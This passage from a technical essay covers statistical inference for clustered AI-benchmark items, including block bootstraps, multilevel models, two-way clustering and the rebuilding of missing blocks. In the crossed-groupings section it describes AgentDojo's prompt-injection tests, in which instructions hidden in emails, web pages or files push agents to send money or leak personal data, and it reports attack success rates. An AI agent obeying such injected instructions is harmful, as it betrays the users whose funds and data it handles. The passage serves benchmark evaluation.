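This is a weighted average of the template's observed rate and the overall rate, with more weight on the observed rate in larger templates. Suppose θ is 12% and d is 4, so r is 0.2. A template with five harmful responses out of five gets an estimate of 61%, and one with 30 out of 30 gets 90%. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It helps a developer who wants to know which templates are worst, because small templates with unlucky results tend to top a list of raw rates.

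In practice the analyst doesn't know θ or d. In a Bayesian analysis, they give each a prior distribution, combine the priors with the data, and report a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing θ if the model and the priors are right.

The block bootstrap needs independent blocks too, but the beta-binomial model adds several assumptions:

- The templates' rates follow a beta distribution.
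- Responses to one template are independent once its rate is known. Every pair of items in every template then has the same correlation, which can't be negative. The swapped name orders in BBQ can break this.
- A template's rate is unrelated to its size. In the earlier example where large templates were more harmful, the harm rate was 14% with items weighted equally and 8% with templates weighted equally. With r = 0.1, a multilevel model would give roughly 10%, which answers neither question.

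*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) uses a block bootstrap for accuracy scores because the resulting intervals allow for any dependence among prompts for the same item and any variation in the number of prompts per item.

### How a multilevel model recovers the paired and clustered tests

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, connects multilevel models to Miller's formulas. The score of language model k on item i of template g is

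score = μ + α_k + u_g + δ_i + ε,

where α_k is the language model's own effect, u_g is a random effect of the template, δ_i is a random effect of the item, and ε is what remains. With two language models and no templates, the standard F test of whether their α's differ is the square of Miller's paired t statistic, so the two tests always agree.

For one model's score, the template effect gives any two items from the same template a covariance of τ², the variance of u_g. Summing over pairs, as in the design effect, gives Σm_g(m_g − 1)τ²/n², which is the average amount that Miller's clustered formula adds to the ordinary variance. The two estimates can differ when correlation is much stronger in some templates than in others, because Miller's formula uses the products of score deviations within each template, while the multilevel model applies one pooled τ² to all templates.

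The equation above does not give the clustered formula for paired differences, although Mandujano Reyes says that this formula is also a special case. Both language models share u_g, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the remaining differences are independent. To recover the clustered comparison, the equation needs another random effect, v_gk, for each combination of template and language model, which is the interaction that item-level tests ignore.

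In the 80-item example, the multilevel model without v_gk gives p = 0.004 for the difference between A and B, about the same as an item-level test. With v_gk, and because the blocks are equal in size, the model gives the same result as a t-test on one estimate per template, p = 0.20. An analyst can therefore include templates in a multilevel model but, by omitting v_gk, still treat the paired differences as independent, the same problem that Aarts and colleagues found in neuroscience.

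Mandujano Reyes also applied the equation to six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. With only a subject effect, the standard error for a difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of the item-level paired test. The question effect therefore restores the benefit of pairing, but the comparison still does not account for differences between models that vary by subject.

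The multilevel model is convenient for comparing many language models at once. In simulations with four equally good language models, six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, while a single overall F test produced one 5.2% of the time. On the real data, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and 3 did afterwards.

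Multilevel software can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of the simulations, the program set both random-effect variances to zero when fitting weakly clustered yes-or-no scores, and so treated the items as independent.

### A simulation that favours its own model

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue for Bayesian methods on small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies intervals of 1.96 standard errors in large samples.) They simulated clustered benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items:

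1. Draw the true success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and d from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Draw a success rate for each block from the beta distribution above, and then draw the scores.
3. Compute intervals by each method, and record whether they contain θ.

They used 100 values of θ and 200 datasets for each value and size. Their Bayesian method draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the same distributions as in step 1. It weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed block totals, resamples the pairs by weight, and takes percentiles of θ. The Bayesian method was the only one with correct coverage at every size. Intervals from Miller's clustered standard error contained θ too rarely on small benchmarks.

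The Bayesian method was almost certain to pass this test because, when the true value is drawn from the prior and the data from the model, a 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The result confirms that the code works, but not that real benchmarks resemble the model.

Bowyer and colleagues did vary how they chose θ. They drew it from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%, while the analysis still assumed a uniform prior. Coverage stayed close to correct. But the block rates always followed a beta distribution, and d always came from the same exponential distribution.

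That distribution implies very strong clustering. Half of the simulated benchmarks have an r above 0.59, and only about one in 8,000 has an r below 0.1. The rough values from Miller's data were 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09, so the other methods might do better on typical benchmarks than they did here. Only about one of the 10,000 draws from the prior has an r below 0.1, so an analyst with a large, weakly correlated benchmark would need many more draws or a different prior.

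The study by Bowyer and colleagues doesn't establish that multilevel models beat block resampling. They write that they ran their three main methods, including the bootstrap, under both independent and clustered assumptions, but the only bootstrap they describe redraws single data points. They include no permutation test, and they say they know of no readily available frequentist method tailored to clustered data. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) doesn't establish this either, because it tests a hierarchical Bayesian model against a version without clusters and against the ordinary formula for independent items, but not against block resampling.

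### Priors matter most when harm is rare

If a benchmark of 52 templates with ten prompts each produces no harmful responses, the block bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A Bayesian model gives a more sensible interval, but that interval depends heavily on the prior for d.

The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3.4% with the priors of Bowyer and colleagues, and about 0.8% with r fixed at 0.1, as in the previous section. A clean result can't show which choice is better, so a developer and a critic could both use defensible priors and report bounds that differ by a factor of four.

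*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results. For the clean benchmark, a set that contained both priors would give an upper bound between 0.8% and 3.4%. A range is less convenient than a single number, but it shows how much the result depends on the prior.

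Priors matter less when a benchmark has many templates and many harmful responses, because the data largely determine both θ and d. The block bootstrap usually works well in that case too, so the multilevel model has less of an advantage in estimating the overall harm rate.

### Bootstraps on nested data

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested block bootstraps with few blocks. In text classification, one person often writes several of the texts, so the blocks are people. The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's success rate across people had a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives an r of about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of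 people.

With about 30 texts per person, intervals computed as if the texts were independent covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. The plain block bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and its coverage stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. The table shows four better methods with 20 people.

| Method | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull interval with the effective sample size | 93.0% |
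| The same, with a t correction for few blocks | 94.7% |
| Block bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 91.7% |
| Two-stage bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 94.7% |

The Agresti–Coull interval adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula. The pseudo-count bootstraps similarly add one invented person with one success and one failure. Anglin calls the two-stage version hierarchical.

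The two-stage bootstrap succeeds partly by coincidence. By the earlier formula, its double counting makes the interval about 10% too wide here. With 20 blocks, the correction for K and the t multiplier together would widen the interval by about 10%, so omitting them cancels the double counting. With only three texts per person, the double counting adds about 22%, and Anglin found that the two-stage interval was too conservative in that case. The t correction is safer because it depends on the number of blocks, which is the source of the problem.

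Pseudo-counts can also understate the uncertainty about rare harms. Adding an invented template with one harmful and one harmless response to the 52 clean templates changes the bootstrap interval from 0%–0% to roughly 0%–0.6%. The new upper limit is close to the bound for 520 independent prompts, so it includes almost no allowance for clustering. If the responses within each template were either all harmful or all harmless, the bound would be 5.6%.

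Anglin recommends the corrected Agresti–Coull interval for larger blocks and the pseudo-count block bootstrap for blocks of about three. The study covers one success rate and one level of correlation and includes no multilevel model, so its results can't be compared directly with those of Bowyer and colleagues.

### Stable estimates and accurate intervals

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares ordinary intervals, an item-level bootstrap, a block bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian regression on real data from question-answering benchmarks and one benchmark of AI agents. The methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates. On the agent benchmark, the block bootstrap's estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of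 the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

Stability is useful, especially when each agent run is expensive, but it is different from coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. An estimator that always reported a quarter of the observed effect would also be four times less sensitive to the data, yet badly wrong whenever the effect was real. Partial pooling shrinks estimates less drastically than that, and the hierarchical model was also less biased on the question-answering benchmarks, so shrinkage probably doesn't fully explain its stability. To show that the hierarchical model's intervals are more accurate, a study would have to measure their coverage against known true values.

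The comparison also involves both estimates and error bars. A block bootstrap normally leaves the estimate unchanged and puts an interval around it. If a plain average varies a lot when data are scarce, a good interval should be wide enough to reflect that.

The study's software, HiBayES, fits regressions in which each group has its own effect on the log-odds scale, usually drawn from a normal distribution. Analysts who convert the results to an average harm rate have to account for the variation between groups. If the typical template has a harm rate of 1% and the log-odds vary between templates with a standard deviation of 2, the average harm rate is about 4.4%, because a few templates are far more harmful than the typical one. An analyst who converts only the central log-odds value would report 1%.

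### Direct evidence on block permutation

No published study appears to measure how often a block permutation test gives false positives on safety benchmark items, though Ding and colleagues and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* both use the test. When few rearrangements are possible, p-values are coarse, so the latter study sensibly sets a minimum effect size in advance and treats the permutation test only as support.

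The closest evidence comes from market research. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked language models to play shoppers and say whether they would buy a product. The researchers wrote 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers and split them into two halves. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant difference in the answers between them is a false positive. Each paraphrase is a block because all the shoppers see it, and odd wording can push many of their answers in the same direction.

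They compared an ordinary sign test, which treats the shoppers as independent, with a test that flips signs by paraphrase. The table covers nine models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families, with ten paraphrases of each message and five answers from each shopper to each paraphrase. It leaves out a tenth model that always said yes.

| Simulated shoppers | False positives, sign test | False positives, flips by paraphrase |
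|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 32%, average 17% | 1% to 8%, average 4% |
| 50 | 31% to 71%, average 57% | 2% to 8%, average 5% |

Adding shoppers made the ordinary test much worse but left the block test's rate near 5%, as the theory predicts. Each rate is estimated from 200 subsamples, so if the true rate is 5%, the estimate has a standard error of at least 1.5 points.

With five paraphrases, a sign-flip test on blocks can't give an exact p-value below 0.0625, so it should almost never reject at the 5% level. Yet Helm and Priebe report false-positive rates of up to 7% in this case, and detection of a real difference up to 67% of the time. Their software may have run a different test from the one they describe, perhaps one that freely shuffles paraphrases between the two messages. That test would still move whole blocks, but the table would be evidence for a slightly different method.

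Even if the table is right, the setting is easier than most safety benchmarks. All blocks are the same size, and the study compares two messages for one model instead of two models on one set of items. It also doesn't test severe failures confined to a few templates, which are the main threat to the sign flip.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, come closer to ordinary benchmark data. They compared each language model with itself, using two halves of a set of prompt wordings and answer orders, so any winner was a false one. Their method picks a winner only if the results agree with and without worked examples in the prompt. It produced a false winner 3.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a method that averaged the two settings. But their error control assumes independently drawn items, so it doesn't cover clustered ones.

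### The missing simulation

Researchers could fill this gap without running any new language models. They would need item-level scores for many models on a benchmark with documented blocks, such as BBQ with its 325 templates or AgentHarm with its 110 base tasks. The simulation would treat the benchmark as the whole population:

1. Choose two models and calculate the gap between their scores on the full benchmark. This is the true gap, D.
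2. Subtract D from every paired difference. The average difference is now exactly zero, while the real dependence and the real skew between templates remain.
3. Draw 6, 8, 14, 20 or 50 whole templates at random with replacement.
4. Test for a difference at the 5% level with item-level sign flips, block sign flips and the t-test on one estimate per block. For the block bootstrap and a multilevel model, use the original scores and check whether the 95% interval contains D.
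5. Repeat 10,000 times. The share of errors is each method's false-positive rate, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

The multilevel model should include the template-by-model effect. If templates differ in size, it should also average its predictions over items, because D gives every item equal weight.

Subtracting D is better than the more obvious ways of creating data without a difference. Swapping the two models' labels for random whole templates would make the block totals symmetric by construction, so the block sign flip would pass automatically. Comparing a model with itself, as Li and Ni do, gives a true null hypothesis, but the only template-specific differences left are those the prompt format causes.

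The simulation should cover many pairs of models, because dependence varies a lot between pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found values of r for the paired difference ranging from slightly below zero to 0.036 on a single benchmark. The most informative pairs would be those in which one model rarely fails, but fails on whole templates when it does. For these pairs, block totals are strongly skewed, the sign flip loses its guarantee about averages, and the beta distribution may also fit poorly.

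## Items that belong to several groupings at once

So far, each item has belonged to one block. But a prompt made by putting a topic into a template belongs to both a topic group and a template group. If evaluators collect several responses to each prompt, those responses are also grouped by prompt. Which units an analyst should resample depends on whether the groupings are nested or crossed.

### Nested groupings

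Groupings are nested when every small group lies inside a single larger one. Suppose a benchmark has 50 templates, ten prompts per template and five responses per prompt. Two responses to the same prompt always share a template, so every dependent pair among the 2,500 responses lies inside one template. Drawing whole templates, with all their prompts and responses, preserves the dependence within prompts and within templates. *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) gives the same rule for survey data, where the state is the block if households are nested in states.

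The number of blocks is then the number of groups at the top, which can be very small. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of a temporary dip in language models' performance during training, resamples templates and then items within them. It has only three template groups in one setting and four in another. With three, one resample in nine contains only a single template, drawn three times. The study also reports intervals from resampling that keeps each item's evaluations together but ignores templates, and it relies on neither set of intervals alone. Reporting both discloses the problem fairly, but the second set can't make up for the shortage of templates.

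### Crossed groupings

Two groupings are crossed when groups in each contain items from several groups in the other, as when an author fills every template with every topic. For example, *SORRY-Bench* applies every type of rewording to every request.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files an agent reads. Within each of four simulated environments, it pairs every user task (such as paying a bill) with every injection task (the attacker's goal, such as sending money to a stranger), so each item shares its user task with some items and its injection task with others.

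| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

By 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

No single set of blocks separates these cases cleanly. Blocking by user task splits up cases that share an injected instruction, and blocking by injection task splits up cases that share a user task. Merging all related cases doesn't help much, because every user task in an environment is linked to every injection task there. Each environment then becomes one block, which leaves only four blocks.

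### Twenty templates and twenty topics

Suppose an author fills each of 20 templates with each of the same 20 topics, for 400 items. The score of the item from template i and topic j is

score = mean + a_i + b_j + e_ij,

where a_i is the template's effect, b_j is the topic's effect and e_ij is everything left over. All of these are independent. Let templates account for 10% of an item's variance, topics for another 10%, and the remainder for 80%. Two items that share a template then have a correlation of 0.1, as do two that share a topic.

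Each item shares its template with 19 others and its topic with a different 19. The design effect is therefore

1 + (19 × 0.1) + (19 × 0.1) = 4.8,

and the 400 items are worth about 83 independent ones. Had the author used 400 different topics, 20 for each template, the design effect would be only 2.9.

Blocking on templates leaves out the topic effects entirely. Every template contains the same 20 topics, so a topic that draws many harmful responses raises all 20 template totals by the same amount. The block bootstrap and the clustered formula measure how much those totals differ, so they miss a shift common to all of them. This leaves 20 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 2.8, or 58% of the true variance. For a harm rate of 12%, the true standard error is 3.6 percentage points, while blocking on templates gives 2.7 and treating items as independent gives 1.6.

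The table shows how this depends on which side matters more. The last column applies the earlier formula for false-positive rates.

| Variance from templates | Variance from topics | True design effect | Design effect when blocking on templates | False positives at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5.75 | 4.75 | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 13% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.75 | 1.75 | 28% |
| 0% | 10% | 2.9 | 0.9 | 27% |

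In the last row, blocking on templates is slightly worse than not blocking. The block sign flip by template has nearly the same false-positive rates, because several bad topics can push every template total in the same direction. For a comparison of two models, the percentages refer to the paired difference.

Blocking on templates misses the topic effects, but it still gives the right variance if the 20 topics are the complete list of harms in a company's policy. In that case, the claim doesn't extend to other topics.

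The attacker's goals in AgentDojo are clearly examples from a larger set, and they strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one Travel injection task, which required booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal data, never succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 47.7% against GPT-4o, plus or minus 3.9 points, using a formula that treats the 629 cases as independent. On average, however, a case shares its injection task with about 26 others and its user task with about six. If we assume that each kind of task accounts for 10% of the variance, the design effect would be about 4.2 and the margin about 8 points. Most of the extra variance would then come from the 27 injection tasks.

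*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare attacks on agents that have a long accumulated history with attacks on agents starting fresh. Its bootstrap resamples whole injection targets and keeps each target's paired results together. Each target has three labels, including its environment, but the bootstrap treats targets that share a label as independent. This matters little for the main effects because they are large. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the accumulated history raised attack success by 35.1 points (interval 30.6 to 39.5), and an interval twice as wide would still be far from zero.

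### Adding two variances and subtracting a third

Cameron and colleagues' two-way clustered variance needs only the one-way formula, used three times:

1. Calculate the clustered variance with templates as blocks.
2. Calculate it with topics as blocks.
3. Calculate it with each template–topic combination as a block. With one item per combination, this is the ordinary item-level variance. With several responses per combination, they all go into one block.
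4. Add the first two and subtract the third.

The subtraction prevents double counting. Steps 1 and 2 both include the pairs of items that share a template and a topic.

In the 20-by-20 example, the estimate averages 2.8 + 2.8 − 1.0 = 4.6, which is 4% below the true value of 4.8. The subtraction removes slightly too much because the topic effects had already cancelled out of the template totals, and the template effects had cancelled out of the topic totals.

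The estimate can also be negative, when the third variance exceeds the sum of the other two. In Cameron and colleagues' experience, this is infrequent and occurs mainly when there are very few blocks and no real need for a second grouping. They suggest then using the larger of the two one-way standard errors. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, recommend always using the largest of the three standard errors (two one-way and one two-way), which also guards against estimates that are positive but implausibly small. Leaving out the subtraction also avoids negative values, but it roughly doubles the estimated variance if the items are independent.

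Both groupings need enough blocks. The usual t multiplier has degrees of freedom equal to the smaller number of blocks minus one, so it is 2.09 for the 20-by-20 benchmark and 2.57 for AgentDojo's Workspace environment, which has 40 user tasks but only six injection tasks. MacKinnon and colleagues also replace each of the three variances with its cluster-jackknife version, which made tests much more accurate in many of their simulations.

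### Drawing both sides

The pigeonhole bootstrap, which Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied for data such as film ratings, draws the two groupings separately:

1. Draw 20 templates with replacement.
2. Independently draw 20 topics with replacement.
3. Keep the items where a drawn template meets a drawn topic. If a template came up twice and a topic three times, their item appears six times.
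4. Recompute the score, and repeat several thousand times.

For AgentDojo, an analyst would resample user tasks and injection tasks separately within each environment. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends this method to any number of crossed groupings, such as templates, topics and languages.

The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data, even for a plain average over a complete table. The pigeonhole version overestimates the standard error because it counts the leftover variation about three times, through the template draws, the topic draws, and their combinations. In the 20-by-20 example, Owen's exact formula gives an average design effect of 6.0 instead of 4.8, so the standard error is about 12% too large. If neither templates nor topics matter, it is about 67% too large. The excess becomes negligible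 when there are many templates and many topics and both have real effects. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method is valid in large samples for means and for many smooth functions of the data.

Owen tried the pigeonhole bootstrap on 100 million Netflix ratings, where Sunday's average was 0.02 stars higher than Tuesday's. On average, a rating shared its film with about 56,200 others, so even weak film effects could make an item-level standard error far too small. The difference between Sunday and Tuesday was still about eight pigeonhole standard errors from zero.

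### Permutation that respects both groupings

Guo, Toulis and Wang developed an exact test for crossed data in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026). It suits questions about an attribute of the items, such as whether longer prompts get more harmful responses. The scores go in a table with a row for each template and a column for each topic. The test shuffles whole rows and whole columns of scores and leaves the attribute in place. Scores that shared a template before the shuffle still share one afterwards, and the same is true of topics.

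The test assumes that these shuffles leave the joint distribution of the errors unchanged, where the errors are the parts of the scores that the attribute and any control variables don't explain. This assumption holds if templates and topics have independent random effects. If there are no control variables, the proof that one-way block permutation is exact also applies here without changes.

Control variables complicate the test, because shuffling the scores also moves the control variables' effects. Guo and colleagues handle this in three steps:

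1. For each shuffle, remove from the data everything that the control variables could explain, in both their original and their shuffled positions.
2. Calculate the observed statistic once for each shuffle's version of this adjustment, and keep the smallest value.
3. Compare that smallest value with the statistics from the shuffled scores.

Taking the smallest value guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5% but makes the test conservative. Guo and colleagues measured the rates in 10,000 simulations per setting. The table shows the results for 25 rows and 25 columns, with an error correlation of 0.05 within rows.

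| Attribute's distribution | Error correlation within columns | Permutation | Wild cluster bootstrap | Two-way t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.15 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| normal | 0.9 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| skewed | 0.15 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| skewed | 0.9 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 11.6% |

They tried two t-tests, and the one shown had the higher rates. With 45 rows and columns, the permutation test's rate was still at most 2.5%, and the wild cluster bootstrap's ranged from 5.1% to 8.0%. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, one reason for the bootstrap's errors is that no existing version of it reproduces dependence along both groupings.

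In the simulations, the test's conservatism reduced its power only slightly. The t-tests had slightly more power, but part of that advantage came from their excess false positives. Gaps in the table can reduce power much more, because the test uses only complete rectangles of data that share no rows or columns. If a fixed share of combinations is missing at random, the largest complete rectangle grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. AgentDojo's four environments already form such rectangles.

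Like the shuffles used for time series, the row-and-column shuffle can't compare two models' average scores. Guo and colleagues also describe a version that flips the signs of whole rows and columns, but its assumption fails when template and topic effects are additive. If one template makes model A worse on every topic, flipping the signs for half of the topics would make model A appear better on half of that template's items, a pattern the real data would not show.

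An analyst who wants an exact comparison can instead discard some data. Before looking at the scores, the analyst randomly groups the templates into pairs and the topics into pairs, then keeps only the items that combine the first pair of templates with the first pair of topics, the second with the second, and so on. This gives ten blocks of four items, with no template or topic shared between blocks, so the ordinary block sign flip works under its usual symmetry assumption. It uses only 40 of the 400 items, but the standard error is 58% larger than with all of them, because most of the discarded items repeated the same templates and topics. For most comparisons, though, a two-way clustered standard error or a pigeonhole interval for the paired difference is the better choice.

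### An audit that corrected for one side

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests whether a language model is more likely to be right when its repeated answers agree. The data came from 53 students on a graduate course, whom the study calls runners. Each drew 50 answers to every assigned question under two conditions, using prompts they wrote themselves. The questions came from a science test (GPQA Diamond) and a mathematics competition (AIME). The assignments overlapped, so the study has 5,300 results on only 394 different questions. Results can be similar because they share a runner or a question.

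The main bootstrap draws runners, and then questions within each runner, so it treats two runners' results on the same question as unrelated. Ding says that this accounts for clustering by runner but is not a full two-way resample, and adds a second set of intervals from a bootstrap that draws questions instead. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, and every interval of both kinds excluded zero.

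Reporting both intervals doesn't fully correct for the clustering, because each leaves out variation that the other includes. But the published intervals allow a rough check. Adding the two variances without subtracting the third gives a cautious upper estimate of the full variance. For roughly symmetric intervals, the combined half-width is then the square root of the sum of the two squared half-widths. With this estimate, the weakest of the twelve correlations, 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on the science test, has an interval of about 0.03 to 0.37, and all twelve intervals remain above zero.

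The study's comparison of models is less secure. On the science test, the correlation was 0.18 lower for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Drawing runners gives an interval of −0.31 to −0.03 for this difference, but the cautious interval runs from about −0.36 to just above zero. On the mathematics test, the difference was −0.26, and the cautious interval of about −0.43 to −0.09 still excludes zero. A pigeonhole bootstrap, which draws runners and questions separately, would give a better answer for the science test, and Ding has released the data needed to run it.

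## When the blocks are only partly known

Every method described so far needs a list of which items belong together. Many benchmarks have no such list, or an incomplete one. The files may give each prompt's topic but not its template, or name the templates but not the people who wrote them. The analyst then has to infer the blocks and will probably get some of them wrong.

Blocks can be too fine, separating related items, or too coarse, grouping unrelated ones. Individual items can be in the wrong block, and the records can omit a source of dependence entirely. Some of these mistakes are far more serious than others.

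### What a wrong block costs

A block sign flip preserves the product of two paired differences only if both items are in the same recorded block. It therefore reproduces the covariance between items in the same recorded block but loses any covariance between items in different ones. Putting unrelated items in the same block by mistake does little harm, because the products of their paired differences average zero when the models don't differ.

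Suppose the true blocks have m items each, and the recorded blocks keep a share q of the truly related pairs together. The design effect that remains after blocking is

[1 + (m − 1)r] / [1 + q(m − 1)r].

With true blocks of 20 and r = 0.2, the numerator is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Splitting every block in half leaves each item with 9 of its 19 partners, so the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The ratio is 1.71, and the usual formula gives a false-positive rate of 2[1 − Φ(1.96/√1.71)], or 13%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other mistakes, assuming there are many blocks.

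| Recorded blocks | Related pairs kept together | Remaining design effect | False-positive rate of a "5%" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100% | 1.00 | 5% |
| one item in ten in a random wrong block | 81% | 1.18 | 7% |
| each block split into 15 and 5 | 61% | 1.45 | 10% |
| three items in ten in a random wrong block | 49% | 1.68 | 13% |
| each block split in half | 47% | 1.71 | 13% |
| each block split into quarters | 21% | 2.67 | 23% |
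| single items | 0% | 4.80 | 37% |

Scattered errors in block assignment do fairly little harm. Two related items stay together only if neither has moved, so misplacing 10% of items separates about 19% of related pairs. Splitting every block in half is worse, but a nominal 95% interval would still miss the true value no more than about 17% of the time, because the remaining design effect is never above 2 when the within-block correlation r is positive.

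Missing links can do more damage, and the files contain no sign of them. Suppose five people each wrote ten of the 50 templates in the 500-item benchmark, and nobody recorded who wrote which. Suppose also that the correlation r is 0.1 between items from the same template and 0.02 between items from different templates by the same author. Each item shares a template with 9 others and only an author with another 90, so the true design effect is 1 + 0.9 + 1.8 = 3.7. Blocking by template captures only 1.9 of that, which gives a false-positive rate of 16%. The 0.02 correlation would be very hard to notice in the scores, but here it adds twice as much variance as the correlation within templates.

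### Merging true blocks

A block sign flip is still valid when the blocks are too coarse, but only if each coarse block is made up of whole true blocks. Flipping a coarse block then flips every true block inside it, so if flipping any set of true blocks leaves the joint distribution unchanged, flipping any set of coarse blocks does too. The coarse flips also form a group, so the proof of exactness still applies. A coarse grouping that splits true blocks can still separate related items.

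Merging blocks reduces statistical power. Suppose a benchmark has 24 equal blocks with normally distributed totals, and a t-test on those totals has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Merging them into 12 blocks lowers that chance to 76%, and merging them into 6 lowers it to 65%. The sign-flip test loses more power when few blocks remain. With six blocks, it detects a difference only if all six totals favour the same model, which happens 48% of the time in this example.

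When a test shuffles an attribute within blocks, splitting uncertain blocks is safer than merging them. Splitting a true block only removes some valid shuffles, but merging two blocks lets labels move between items that aren't exchangeable. An analyst who is unsure whether two templates are the same should therefore keep them separate when testing whether the social group named in a prompt affects the answers, but merge them when comparing models.

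### Rebuilding blocks from records

The best evidence about blocks is a record of how the items were made, ideally template identifiers. If those are missing, the script that generated the prompts, links to source documents, annotator numbers or upload dates may help. The benchmark's developers may also provide this information if asked.

The economists MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) rebuilt blocks in this way in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*. Their data came from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small classes, regular classes, or regular classes with a teacher's aide. The data had no classroom identifier, so they treated pupils as classmates if they had the same school, the same class type, and a teacher of the same race, experience, highest degree and career stage. This gave 330 classrooms for 3,989 pupils. The method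 would merge two classes of the same type in one school if their teachers had identical records, but this probably happened rarely, because the largest rebuilt class had only 29 pupils. The economists point out that merging classes, unlike splitting a real one, would be harmless.

The rebuilding rule therefore errs in the safe direction, as long as the records are consistent. If two pupils' files gave different years of experience for the same teacher, the rule would split the class. Likewise, it would split an author's prompts if a benchmark spelled the author's name two ways. Missing entries are harder to handle, because giving each unattributed prompt its own block may split an author's work, while putting them all in one block still separates them from any attributed prompts by the same authors.

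### Linking near-copies

Without records, an analyst can look for shared origins in the text of the prompts. The usual approach is to measure the similarity of every pair of prompts, link the pairs above a threshold, and treat each connected group as a block. Two prompts are in the same block if a path of links joins them, even if they aren't similar to each other.

The threshold can greatly change the number of blocks. For example, eight prompts might have similarities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.78, 0.88, 0.83, 0.72 and 0.93 between successive prompts, and below 0.70 between all other pairs.

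| Threshold | Links | Blocks | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | every prompt alone | 8 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 1–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–8 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1–6, 7–8 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1–8 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.70, a chain joins all eight prompts, although only 7 of the 28 pairs pass and the first and last prompts may have nothing in common.

On a real benchmark, a few accidental links can have the same effect. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that when links are placed at random, one giant connected group appears once the average node has more than one link. Suppose a detector correctly links all ten items within each of 50 templates but also links one in 2,500 of the pairs from different templates. There are 122,500 such pairs, so it makes 49 false links. Each template then has about two false links on average, which is enough to join roughly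 four-fifths of the templates into one block. In practice, false links aren't random and probably concentrate among prompts on similar topics, so the merging would be less even.

A stricter rule puts prompts in one block only if every pair of them passes the threshold. This prevents chains, but it can split real blocks. At a threshold of 0.80, prompts 4 and 6 would no longer share a block, even if the author edited 4 to make 5 and edited 5 to make 6. For block sign flips, connected groups are safer unless they leave too few blocks. In that case, raising the threshold is reasonable, but the analyst should do so before seeing the scores.

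If part of a benchmark has documented templates, the analyst can check the detector directly by running it on that part and measuring the share of same-template pairs it keeps together. That share is q in the formula above. With 20 items per block and r = 0.2, a detector that keeps 80% of the pairs together leaves a false-positive rate of about 7%. The undocumented templates may be harder to detect, though.

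### Clustering prompts by meaning

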